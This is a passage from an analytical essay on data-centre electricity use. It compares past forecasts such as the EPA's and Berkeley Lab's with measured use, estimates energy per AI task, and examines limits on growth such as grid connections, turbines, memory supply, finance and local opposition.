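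Other economists disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data centres modestly lowered average US prices between 2015 and 2024. To isolate the effect of data centres, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences where data centres go but should have no other effect on electricity prices. They attribute the decrease to more customers sharing the same fixed costs, as in the first row of the price table. AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that associates growing demand with lower prices from 2019 to 2024, and an official review in Virginia that found current rates divided costs fairly between data centres and other customers.

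Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that data centres raise electricity prices, but only after a delay. That makes sense if a new customer starts paying towards existing costs at once, while the cost of new equipment reaches bills only after regulators approve it. A study that ended soon after most of its data centres opened would then capture more of the benefit than of the cost.

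It isn't yet clear whether data centres raised or lowered the average American's electricity bill before 2025, but the average effect was small either way. These studies all look at data centres that were built, mostly before the current boom, so they can't show what customers would pay if utilities built for a 400 GW queue and only a tenth of that demand arrived.

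## How earlier forecasts compare with measured use

Forecasts of how much electricity computers will use have been badly wrong in both directions. Two well-known American forecasts, from 1999 and 2007, were far too high, and one from 2016 was too low because it did not account for AI.

Few countries meter data centres separately, so the "measured" figure is usually a later estimate based on better information about the equipment in use. These estimates are also revised. A forecast can miss because electricity use grew faster or slower than expected, or because researchers later revised the figure it started from. Executives who think today's forecasts are too low presumably expect faster growth, rather than a revision to the starting figure.

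### The internet in 1999

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of America's electricity. They put the share at 13% with all other computers included, and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article and the long dispute that followed.

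One of the biggest errors was Huber and Mills's assumption that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and others replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts. Averaged over the year, an office PC with its monitor and printer drew only 60 watts, because people switch equipment off and it uses less power when idle. They added that Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business PCs as there were.

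The article's average user was online for 12 hours a week, or 624 hours a year. At 1,000 watts, that comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, which the article gave as "about 1,000". At 150 watts, it comes to about 94 kilowatt-hours.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the same laboratory repeated the calculation with measured data and cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of the national total. Mills had told Congress that the wider digital economy used 13%. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3%, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

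Mills defended the estimate by arguing that computing equipment was hidden in the "other" category of commercial electricity use in official statistics, which came to more than 300 TWh. Koomey answered that just under two thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers.

National electricity sales also counted against Mills. They grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, but by only 2.1% a year over the next few years, when internet use was growing rapidly. If the internet had quickly started using a lot of electricity, total growth should have sped up unless other uses fell. Koomey treated this as evidence rather than proof because the period was so short.

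Mills had written the underlying study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association. The errors Koomey found all made electricity use look higher.

### The doubling that didn't happen

The next big forecast used better data but was still much too high. Congress had requested the study from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Berkeley Lab led the work. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that American data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. It projected that they would use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. Peak demand would rise from 7 GW to 12 GW, which would require ten more power plants.

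In *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, Koomey (2011) found that American data centers' electricity use grew by about 36% between 2005 and 2010, after doubling in the previous five years. Berkeley Lab (2016) later put the 2005–2010 increase at only 24%, followed by another 4% between 2010 and 2014, when use reached 70 TWh. Those figures imply about 68 TWh in 2011, which makes the EPA projection for that year almost 50% too high.

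Koomey's main explanation was that companies had installed fewer servers than expected. Shipments had grown by 15% a year between 2000 and 2005, but growth fell to 5% a year over the next five years, according to Koomey's *Surprise!*. The slowdown was due partly to the 2009 recession and partly to virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several. Brown and colleagues had warned that they couldn't be sure how far companies would consolidate their servers.

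Actual use was even lower than in the EPA study's "improved operation" scenario, in which companies managed their equipment better but invested little or nothing. In that scenario, savings of about 23 TWh would have left use at 77 TWh or more.

### Why electricity use stayed almost flat

Worldwide, data centres' electricity use rose only from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, or 6%. The number of compute instances, the virtual machines that share physical servers, grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, traced the difference to several gains in efficiency. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, gives the size of each:

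- The number of servers needed per workload fell by a factor of five.
- Servers' energy intensity, roughly the electricity they need for a given amount of computing, fell by a factor of four.
- PUE fell by 25%.
- Storage drives used almost ten times less electricity per terabyte, while total storage capacity grew 26-fold.

Each workload needed one-fifth as many servers as before, so running 6.5 times as many compute instances took only 1.3 times as many servers. PUE also fell by about 25%, so electricity use would have been about 0.98 times its earlier level (1.3 × 0.75) if the average server's power draw had not changed.

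Consolidation saves so much because idle servers waste power. The server in the earlier example draws 10 kW at most and 3 kW when idle. Five of them running at 10% utilisation draw 3.7 kW each, or 18.5 kW in all. One server doing the same work at 50% utilisation draws 6.5 kW, which is 65% less.

Electricity use per compute instance fell by about 20% a year. Without that improvement, the 6.5-fold increase in instances would have raised electricity use to about 1,260 TWh in 2018, more than the IEA now projects for 2030. A forecast that predicted the growth in computing correctly but ignored efficiency would have been too high by a factor of six.

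The most alarming projection of that decade also assumed slow efficiency gains. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015) calculated that communication technology could use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030 if efficiency failed to keep up with the growth in data. The category includes networks and people's own devices as well as data centres. That share of the world total the IEA expects for 2030 would be about 17,000 TWh, or 35 times what data centres used in 2025. Use can no longer reach that level by 2030, but Andrae and Edler presented it as a worst case, so it isn't a failed prediction like the EPA's.

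Masanet and colleagues thought efficiency gains could offset the next doubling of computing after 2018, provided that companies and governments kept pushing for them. Data centres' electricity use has since roughly doubled, to 415 TWh worldwide in 2024 according to the IEA. The forecast could still be right, because computing may have far more than doubled.

### The forecast that missed AI

By 2016, flat electricity use looked normal, and Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. It also modelled three ways of saving energy, which would cut use in 2020 by 10%, 25% or 40%. None of its scenarios included rapid growth in electricity use.

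In 2017, servers with AI chips became numerous enough to raise data centres' total electricity use. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that American data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Their estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than every scenario in the 2016 study, and they attribute the difference to the rise of AI, which that study had not included.

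The 2016 forecast underestimated growth by more than its 2018 figure suggests. It implied a rise from 70 TWh in 2014 to about 72 TWh in 2018, when the outcome was 76 TWh. But the laboratory later lowered its 2014 estimate to 58 TWh, the figure Berkeley Lab (2025) gives, so use grew by about 18 TWh rather than 2 TWh. The table separates the error in growth from the change in the starting figure for this forecast and the EPA's.

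| | EPA projection, 2006 to 2011 | Berkeley Lab projection, 2014 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure at the time | 61 TWh | 70 TWh |
| Starting figure, later estimate | about 57 TWh | 58 TWh |
| Projected growth | at least 64% | about 3% |
| Actual growth | about 20% | 31% |
| Error in the final total | 47% too high | 5% too low |
| Error from growth alone | 37% too high | 22% too low |

The EPA projection was too high mainly because it overestimated growth, and its slightly high starting figure added to the error. The 2016 forecast also started too high, but it greatly underestimated growth, so its final total was almost right.

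The revised starting figure of 58 TWh for 2014 may be too low. About a third of the reduction came from lower estimates of servers' electricity use. The newer model also has a lower PUE, partly because it assumes that cooling systems run as designed. If real systems run less efficiently, the true 2014 figure was higher, and growth from 2014 to 2018 may have been slower than 31%.

Slides from Berkeley Lab, published by the Environmental Law Institute (ELI), show that each study continued the trend of its time. After years of rapid growth, the question was whether use would double again by 2011. Later, when use had been flat for years, the question was whether it would stay flat until 2020, but both times the trend was already changing.

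### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Forecasters who knew about the AI boom have also made errors in both directions. In January 2024, the IEA's *Electricity 2024* projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would together use just over 800 TWh in 2026 (range 620 to 1,050 TWh), up from 460 TWh in 2022. Cryptocurrency made up about 110 TWh of the total in 2022 and 160 TWh in 2026, so data centres alone were projected to grow from 350 to about 640 TWh.

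This projection now looks too high. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so their use would have to grow by about a third in 2026 to reach 640 TWh. The projection's starting figure of 350 TWh for 2022 explains only a little of the gap. According to Down To Earth, use grew by 12% a year in the five years before 2025, which implies about 330 TWh in 2022. Applying the projected growth to 330 TWh gives about 600 TWh in 2026, which would still require growth of almost a quarter in one year.

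A later IEA projection from 2024 erred the other way. The Stated Policies Scenario in October's *World Energy Outlook* had data centres using only about 220 TWh more in 2030 than in 2023. By 2025, two years into that seven-year period, their use had already risen by roughly 115 TWh, more than half the projected increase. In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres would use a total of 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity use, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported.

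Berkeley Lab's recent forecasts started slightly high. In December 2024 it projected that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) have since estimated that they used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range projected for that year. The team also slightly lowered its figures for earlier years, because market researchers had reduced their counts of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the team had revised its assumptions about the power that servers draw when answering users' requests.

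The same update supports the executives' view for later years. Its central case for US data centres is 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the old range, and 649 TWh in 2030. The IEA's 2025 projection for 2030 was about 430 TWh, although its method was broadly similar. Smith and colleagues think the difference shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. If they are right about the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, the world's data centres will use about 1,160 TWh in 2030.

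Reaching 464 TWh by 2028 would require growth of almost 25% a year from 2024. The shipment data behind the forecast are unstable. Recent editions have cut the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half, while raising the expected revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. The central case also assumes that every custom-made AI chip, such as Google's, goes to an American data centre, although some go abroad.

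### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The IEA estimates that use grew 17% in 2025, from 415 TWh to 485 TWh, so the increase does not come from a revised 2024 figure. Growth at a constant rate from 415 TWh in 2024 to the projected 945 TWh in 2030 would have meant about 476 TWh in 2025. Actual use was 2% above that, close enough for the IEA to call it in line with its projections.

This comparison is a weaker test than it seems, because the IEA estimates current use with much the same kind of model as it uses for forecasts. If the model underestimates how much power servers draw, both figures will be too low but will still agree.

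National electricity totals offer a partly independent check. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, American electricity use grew by 2% in 2025, with data centres accounting for around half of the increase. That growth was more than three times the average rate over the previous decade. The United States uses about 4,100 TWh a year, so data centres added roughly 40 TWh, an increase of about 21% on Berkeley Lab's figure of 192 TWh for 2024.

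In 1999, Huber and Mills wrote that microprocessors caused more than half of the growth in electricity use. National totals at the time contradicted the claim that computers were using far more electricity. The totals now fit that claim, though a cold winter also raised American demand in 2025. Data centres now account for a share of the growth close to what Huber and Mills attributed to microprocessors.

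Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Their use grew by about 20% in 2023 but only about 10% in 2024, even as public interest in AI kept rising. Limits on new grid connections around Dublin probably explain part of the slowdown. Ireland is too small to represent the world, but its figures show how quickly growth can change where grid capacity is short.

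No full-year measurement for 2026 exists yet. In its mid-year update, the IEA lists data centres among the causes of a 3.6% rise in the world's electricity use but gives no separate figure for them. The IEA published the latest annual estimates, which cover 2025, in April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*).

### Would growth of 17% a year exceed the forecast?

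To go from 485 TWh in 2025 to the IEA's projected 950 TWh in 2030, data centres' electricity use has to grow by

(950 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 14.4% a year.

If it kept growing at 17%, the total in 2030 would be

485 × 1.17⁵ = about 1,060 TWh,

which is 12% above the projection. The executives who answered "higher" would be right if they had the IEA's figure in mind. Those who answered "much higher" would have a harder time claiming success.

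A year of 17% growth is compatible with 950 TWh, because growth can vary from year to year. If use rose by another 17% in 2026, it would then need to grow by 13.7% a year, slightly less than the 14.4% needed now. Rounding also matters, because growth rates of 16.5% and 17.5% both round to about 17% but lead to 1,040 and 1,090 TWh after five years.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster extends the growth rate of total use or the separate rates for AI-focused sites and other data centres. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused sites used around 150 TWh in 2025, 50% more than the year before. All other data centres used 335 TWh, up about 6%. If both rates continued to 2030, AI-focused sites would use about 1,140 TWh and the rest 455 TWh, a total of almost 1,600 TWh. Extending the growth rate of total use gives 1,060 TWh. The higher figure requires electricity use at AI-focused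 sites to grow more than sevenfold in five years, while the IEA expects it to triple.

American figures give an idea of how wrong such extrapolations can be. The right-hand column of the table shows the error a forecaster would have made by assuming growth would continue at the previous period's rate.

| Period | Growth in US data-centre electricity use | Error from assuming the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
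| 2000 to 2005 | 13.7% a year | |
| 2005 to 2010 | 4.4% a year | 53% too high |
| 2010 to 2014 | 1.0% a year | 14% too high |
| 2014 to 2018 | 7% a year | 21% too low |
| 2018 to 2023 | 18% a year | 39% too low |

The first three growth rates come from Berkeley Lab's 2016 study and the other two from its 2024 study. If extending 17% to 2030 led to errors as large as the worst past errors, actual use would be between 700 and 1,750 TWh. That range is too wide to settle whether 950 TWh is too low. The past rates also each covered four or five years, and a single year's rate is a less reliable guide.

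### What executives said in 2024

At the ADIPEC conference in November 2024, energy executives were already saying that AI's electricity use had surprised them. Tengku Muhammad Taufik, chief executive of the Malaysian oil company Petronas, said that its leaders "may have grossly underestimated the actual gradient" of energy demand over the next four or five years. Sultan Al Jaber described "a power surge that no one anticipated 18 months ago". Both remarks appear in *In Abu Dhabi, the Oil and Gas Industry Gets a Glimpse*, an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT. PE Media Network's *Letter from Abu Dhabi* described AI as the conference's main disruptor and said it could catch much of the industry off guard.

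Taufik was talking about Petronas's own expectations, so the remark can't be checked directly against a published forecast. Anyone at the conference who thought forecasts were too low was right about the *World Energy Outlook* published the month before. Data centres' electricity use has grown much faster than in that edition's main scenario, and the IEA's next projection was far higher. But they would probably have been wrong about the IEA's January 2024 projection for 2026.

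The more specific statements matched measured use less closely. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive of BP, said that each monthly review brought another percentage point of growth in American energy demand. Growth in US electricity use slowed from 2.8% in 2024 to 2% in 2025. Auchincloss may have meant BP's forecasts, or energy other than electricity, so his statement wasn't clearly wrong.

Other speakers cited projections that data centres would need at least 150 GW of new capacity by 2030. The IEA now expects them to add 112 GW between 2025 and 2030. The two figures are comparable only if the speakers meant the capacity of the data centres themselves, not of power plants. In that case, the total will probably fall short of 150 GW, even including the capacity added during 2025.

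The executives' general warning in 2024 proved right, but that is only modest evidence for the 2026 survey result, because the forecasts have since risen. The IEA's October 2024 scenario, which proved too low, had data centres adding about 30 TWh a year until 2030. They added 70 TWh in 2025, and the IEA now projects that they will add 93 TWh a year, about three times the rate in the 2024 scenario. For the executives to be right again, growth would have to exceed the current projection.

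## What could push use above the forecasts or hold it below

An AI company that wants 10 GW of new data centres may find chips for only 7 GW and grid connections for only 5 GW. It will then use 5 GW, even if its customers would have paid for more. When inputs are scarce, the scarcest one limits consumption, and unmet demand only lengthens queues and raises prices.

AI companies already want more than they can get. Spencer and Singh report that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later. Prices rarely rise that much unless buyers are competing for too few goods. Connection queues also suggest that demand exceeds supply, although speculative requests inflate them. The executives may therefore be right about how much electricity companies want, even if data centres end up using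 about as much as the IEA projects.

### Energy per task

AI's electricity demand is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each task takes. Training new models adds to this, but according to Spencer and Singh, most of AI's electricity now goes to running finished models for users.

Tasks differ enormously in how much energy they need:

| Task | Electricity used by the AI chips | Compared with the shortest answer |
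|---|---|---|
| Short text answer, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | 1 |
| Short text answer, large model | 0.31 Wh | 6 times |
| Answer with long reasoning, medium-sized model | 7.6 Wh | 150 times |
| Agent's task without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 23 times |
| Agent's task with reasoning | 50 Wh | 1,000 times |
| Video | roughly 60 to 600 Wh | 1,200 to 12,000 times |

A watt-hour (Wh) is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour. The medium-sized model is the same in both rows, so turning on its reasoning mode multiplied its electricity use by about 150. In this mode, the model writes out long intermediate steps before answering.

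The three text figures are measurements from a benchmark that runs openly available models under identical conditions. Spencer and Singh estimated the agent figures from them, assuming an agent calls the model four to six times. For video, they give only a rule of thumb that it uses hundreds to thousands of times as much electricity as a short text answer. The table's video row applies that rule by multiplying the 0.31 Wh text figure by 200 and 2,000, so it is the least reliable row. Companies' own systems are more carefully tuned than those in a benchmark, so their real figures are probably lower.

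But these figures leave out the rest of the server and the cooling. Adding the allowances for both from the earlier Blackwell example makes the total about 2.2 times as high, so an agent's task with reasoning would take about 110 Wh.

An agent that works for several hours may call the model hundreds of times. If each call uses 10 Wh in the chips, 200 calls would use 2 kWh there and about 4.3 kWh in the whole data centre. The data centre total is more than a fifth of what the IEA's typical household uses in a day.

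If a billion people each asked a large model one short question a day, data centres would use about 0.25 TWh a year to answer them. If they each gave an agent one reasoning task a day, the total would be 39 TWh, and twelve tasks a day each would take more than the 465 TWh that the IEA expects all data centres to add by 2030. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year.

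The tasks people use AI for therefore matter more than how many people use it. Agents also weaken a natural limit on demand. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but agents can work unattended overnight.

### When energy per task falls and use rises

Suppose people give AI systems 100 billion tasks a year, at 2 Wh each. A year later the energy per task has halved and use has tripled:

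100 billion × 2 Wh = 0.2 TWh

300 billion × 1 Wh = 0.3 TWh

If the number of tasks triples while the electricity used per task halves, total use rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If the number of tasks only doubled, the total would stay the same.

The IEA reports that major AI providers had three times as many active users in 2025 as a year earlier, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. This suggests that electricity use per user fell by about half. The estimate is rough because AI-focused data centres also train models, and other data centres handle some users' requests.

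The energy needed for a given task has fallen much faster, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA. If that rate applied to everything AI-focused sites did in 2025, and their electricity use still rose by half, they did about 15 times as much work as the year before. With three times as many users, that is five times as much work per user. More of them used reasoning models and agents, which do far more work per request, so the number of requests per user probably rose less than fivefold.

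Efficiency may not keep improving tenfold a year. Spencer and Singh cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year. Leading AI chips also do 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year. Together, these gains improve efficiency about fourfold a year. The rest of a tenfold gain has to come from running models more efficiently, for example by processing many users' requests together, storing results for reuse or calculating with less precise numbers. Companies can't repeat all of those savings indefinitely, and improvements in chips are gradually slowing.

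If the work grew fifteenfold again but energy per task fell only to a quarter, AI companies would want 3.75 times as much electricity. They couldn't get that much within a year, but slower efficiency gains could make the gap between the electricity they want and what is available much wider.

### Does cheaper AI raise use?

Greater efficiency makes a task cheaper, so people do more of it. When the extra use takes more energy than the efficiency saves, economists call the result the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

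Whether greater efficiency raises or lowers total electricity demand depends on how strongly AI use responds to cost. Suppose energy and cost per task both halve. If use rises by 40%, total electricity demand falls by 30%, but if use rises by 180%, the total rises by 40%. The total stays the same if use doubles, which economists describe as a price elasticity of one.

Lower costs surely didn't cause all the growth in AI use in 2025, because models also became more capable and companies built AI into products that people already used. Attributing all the growth to lower costs gives an elasticity of about 1.2. Without the other changes it might have been below one, in which case cheaper AI alone would have reduced electricity use. Spencer and Singh think efficiency gains are encouraging wider adoption, but they don't estimate how much of the growth lower costs caused. Efficiency gains don't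 inevitably lead to much higher electricity use. Between 2010 and 2018, they offset almost all the growth in data centres' computing.

Efficiency gains would reduce electricity use only once companies had enough chips for all the work they wanted to do. If every available chip is busy and customers are waiting, halving the energy per task lets the same chips do twice as many tasks for the same electricity. For the next few years, forecasters will therefore learn more from counting chips and grid connections than from measuring the energy a chatbot uses per answer.

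Some executives may have been thinking of electricity that AI uses, or causes others to use, outside data centres. Robots and cars with AI on board need power too, though Spencer and Singh consider the amount uncertain. They also estimate that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world demand for all kinds of energy by 0.9% to 2.6% in 2035. Existing uses of AI, such as controlling industrial processes, could save about 3% of final energy consumption by then if companies adopted them widely. Forecasts of data-centre electricity include none of these effects, so the survey's phrase "AI-driven electricity demand" could cover much more than they do.

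### Delayed demand and lost demand

Most limits on data centres delay electricity use rather than prevent it. A company that waits three years for a transformer still opens its data centre and then uses as much electricity as it had planned.

| Limit | Wait, quantity or sum at stake | Effect on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | 5 to 10 years in many places | Delays it, or moves it elsewhere |
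| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Delays it |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Delays it |
| High-end memory | Enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year | Delays it, until at least late 2027 |
| Finance | $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030 | Can remove it |
| Local opposition | 20 US projects worth $98 billion, blocked or delayed in three months | Delays or moves it, and sometimes removes it |

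Even a delay that doesn't reduce eventual demand would lower electricity use in a given year. In the IEA's central projection, data centres' use grows by about 14% a year, so a one-year delay across the board would cut their 2030 use from 945 TWh to about 827 TWh. An executive could therefore predict the eventual size of demand correctly and still be wrong about 2030.

A delay can also end a project. During a five-year wait, AI models may become so efficient that the developer no longer needs the site, or the developer may run out of money.

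### Grid connections, transformers and turbines

*Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), an article about the IEA's November *World Energy Outlook*, reports that a data centre takes two or three years to build and a new high-voltage line or substation about twice as long. If work on both started in late 2026, the data centre would be ready in 2028 or 2029 and the line between 2030 and 2032. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has warned about the same mismatch, according to *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (Global Issues, 2026).

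O'Sullivan reports that the IEA has used satellite images to identify 93 large AI factories under construction, which will need about 50 GW, as much as Great Britain's peak demand. The *Outlook* projects that data centres will add 120 GW by the end of the decade, so these sites account for around 40% of the increase. Construction takes two or three years, so developers can start work on the rest as late as 2027 and still finish before 2030, provided they have power.

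The IEA's 120 GW is only about 7% above the 112 GW in its April tables. If both figures cover the same years, the difference is some further evidence that the IEA raised its projection during 2026.

In several large markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak. Utilities there can't connect them all just by carrying more power on existing lines. A developer who can't wait for a connection may build in another country, which lowers the local forecast but leaves the world total unchanged.

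Both the grid and data centres need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Delivery takes two to three years, roughly as long as building a data centre, so a developer who orders early may lose little time.

The shortage of gas turbines is a more serious problem. Kitson reports an IEA projection that natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030. A power company that orders a turbine in late 2026 may not receive it until late 2031. Spencer and Singh put American orders in 2025 at about 54 GW, slightly over 40% of the world total. That implies worldwide orders of roughly 130 GW, which would take the leading manufacturers more than two years to fill at their capacity of 50 to 60 GW a year.

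Data centres are only part of the cause of the queue for turbines. About 10% of the American orders were for turbines that would power data centres directly. Another 24 GW went to states where data centres' electricity use is already high or growing fast, and some of those turbines would have been needed anyway. If AI companies cut their plans, the queue would get shorter but wouldn't disappear.

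### Chip packaging and memory

In packaging, the last stage of making an AI chip, the manufacturer encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. A shortage of packaging capacity held back production in 2025. Since then, the tighter limit has been high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy.

A leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023, and by 2027 a leading system will have more than 1,000. This memory also takes up three times as much factory capacity as the same quantity of ordinary memory. Manufacturers are building new plants, but each takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

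Spencer and Singh cite analysts' estimates that current production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA's central projection has companies installing about 20 GW a year by 2030. Suppose manufacturers reached the 25 GW maximum in both 2026 and 2027, and installed 10 GW more over the two years than 20 GW a year would give. At the IEA's average use and PUE for 2030, those extra servers would use

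10 GW × 0.48 × 1.29 × 8,760 hours = about 54 TWh a year.

That would raise the 2030 total by 6%. A much larger increase would have to come from servers installed in 2028 and 2029, after the new memory plants open, or from companies running their servers harder.

In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) describes power grids rather than AI chips as the real bottleneck, but either can be the bottleneck depending on the place. A company with a connected but half-empty building in Texas is waiting for chips, while one with a warehouse full of chips near Dublin is waiting for the grid. This matters for forecasts because the memory shortage should ease two or three years before most new power lines are ready.

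The war in the Middle East has also put chip production at risk. Chip factories need helium to cool their equipment and keep it clean, and no other gas works as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict, and strikes on its plants forced it to cut production. When Spencer and Singh wrote, manufacturers were still relying on stocks and other suppliers. A long interruption would mainly affect Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips and bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf.

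### Finance after the fall in AI shares

If investors provide less money, data-centre growth could slow more permanently than it would from a wait for transformers. Spencer and Singh estimate that the IEA's projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can fund themselves. Leading technology and cloud companies have announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026, which will take almost all the cash the biggest of them generate. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

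AI shares then fell sharply. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the sell-off to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

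When share prices fall, large technology companies can keep building because they can pay from their profits. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, often called neo-clouds, have to borrow or sell new shares, and both become more expensive when investors are nervous. Neo-clouds' market value more than doubled between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026 in the previous scare. Spending plans for 2026 still rose by 75%.

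A funding shortfall of $500 billion would lower the 2030 total by about 47 TWh, or 5%. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers. At $45,000, each $100 billion that companies fail to raise removes about 2.2 GW, or 9 TWh a year at the IEA's average use. The shortfall would affect only unbuilt sites, because if the owner of a finished data centre went bankrupt, someone would probably buy it cheaply and keep it running.

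EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) describes a Bank of America note of 23 October that puts data center spending at $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2028. If 2027 spending were midway between those figures, companies would spend more than $4.6 trillion over the three years, well above the IEA's figure for five years.

This is one of the better arguments for higher electricity forecasts, but the bank may count spending that the IEA leaves out. And when memory prices rise tenfold, companies can spend far more without getting many more servers. The note also came out before the worst of the sell-off in November.

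### Local opposition

In the second quarter of 2025, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 data center projects worth $98 billion, according to a count by Data Center Watch that Spencer and Singh cite. At $45,000 per kilowatt, that is about 2.2 GW of capacity. The capacity could be several times larger, because the announced cost of a project often covers the building but not the chips.

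If opponents blocked or delayed 2.2 GW of projects every quarter, they would affect almost 9 GW a year, compared with the 22 GW or so that the IEA expects the world to add annually. The capacity actually lost would be smaller, because some projects would only be delayed and a developer turned away by one county will often try another.

Opposition to data centres could have a wider effect through state politics. At least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and voters angry about electricity bills may want to end them. Losing a tax break wouldn't usually stop a large project, but it would make the project harder to finance. Some governments elsewhere are encouraging data centres. India adopted new tax incentives in its 2026 budget, and Singapore, which paused new data centres in 2019, has ended the pause and invited applications for 200 MW.

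### Building power plants on site

A developer who can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines at the data centre. This power is expensive, partly because the site needs spare turbines. Spencer and Singh calculate that it can cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States if each turbine is available 85% of the time. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power.

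AI companies may still find it worthwhile to pay more for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. At a load factor of 70%, one kilowatt of data-centre capacity uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year. Over five years, that electricity would cost about $1,800 at the grid price and $6,100 at $200 per megawatt-hour. The $4,300 difference is about a tenth of what the data centre and its computers cost, which is $45,000 per kilowatt. If the equipment lasted five years, leaving it idle for one of those years would waste up to $9,000 per kilowatt.

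For the same reason, high electricity prices are unlikely to limit AI's consumption much. Households and factories would cut back long before an AI company did.

The main difficulty is getting the turbines. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to follow 63 planned power plants for data centres, with a combined capacity of 50 GW:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | nearly 90% | 75% |
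| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% | about 5% |

By February 2026, developers had at least started work on about a quarter of the capacity, or 13 GW. That is close to the lower end of the 15 to 27 GW the IEA expects by 2030. To reach the upper end, developers would have to start, equip and finish about 14 GW more in under five years, and a newly ordered turbine can take that long to arrive.

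Onsite plants with 15 to 27 GW of capacity could supply 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand, because some turbines would be kept as spares. Spencer and Singh estimate that onsite plants could cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity up to 2030. Most new sites would therefore still need the grid.

Gas turbines are also slow to follow sudden swings in power demand from AI workloads. In one documented case, a block of training servers went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical fast-starting turbine needs about five minutes to reach full power, so the site needs batteries to cover the gap. A site with a single gas pipeline would also lose every turbine at once, including the spares, if the pipeline failed.

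### Using less at peak hours

Grids often have spare capacity for most of the year and run short only in the busiest hours, such as hot afternoons. A data centre that agrees to use less at those times may be able to connect before the utility has built new lines. The IEA recommends that grid operators consider these "non-firm" connections, which do not guarantee full supply at all times.

The data centre would give up very little electricity. Take a 1 GW campus that draws 800 MW on average and uses 7 TWh a year. If it halved its draw for 100 hours a year, it would use 40 GWh less, about 0.6% of its annual use. If the agreement allowed it to open three years earlier, it would use about 21 TWh before it could otherwise have opened. Flexible connections therefore raise near-term consumption, even though they lower peak demand.

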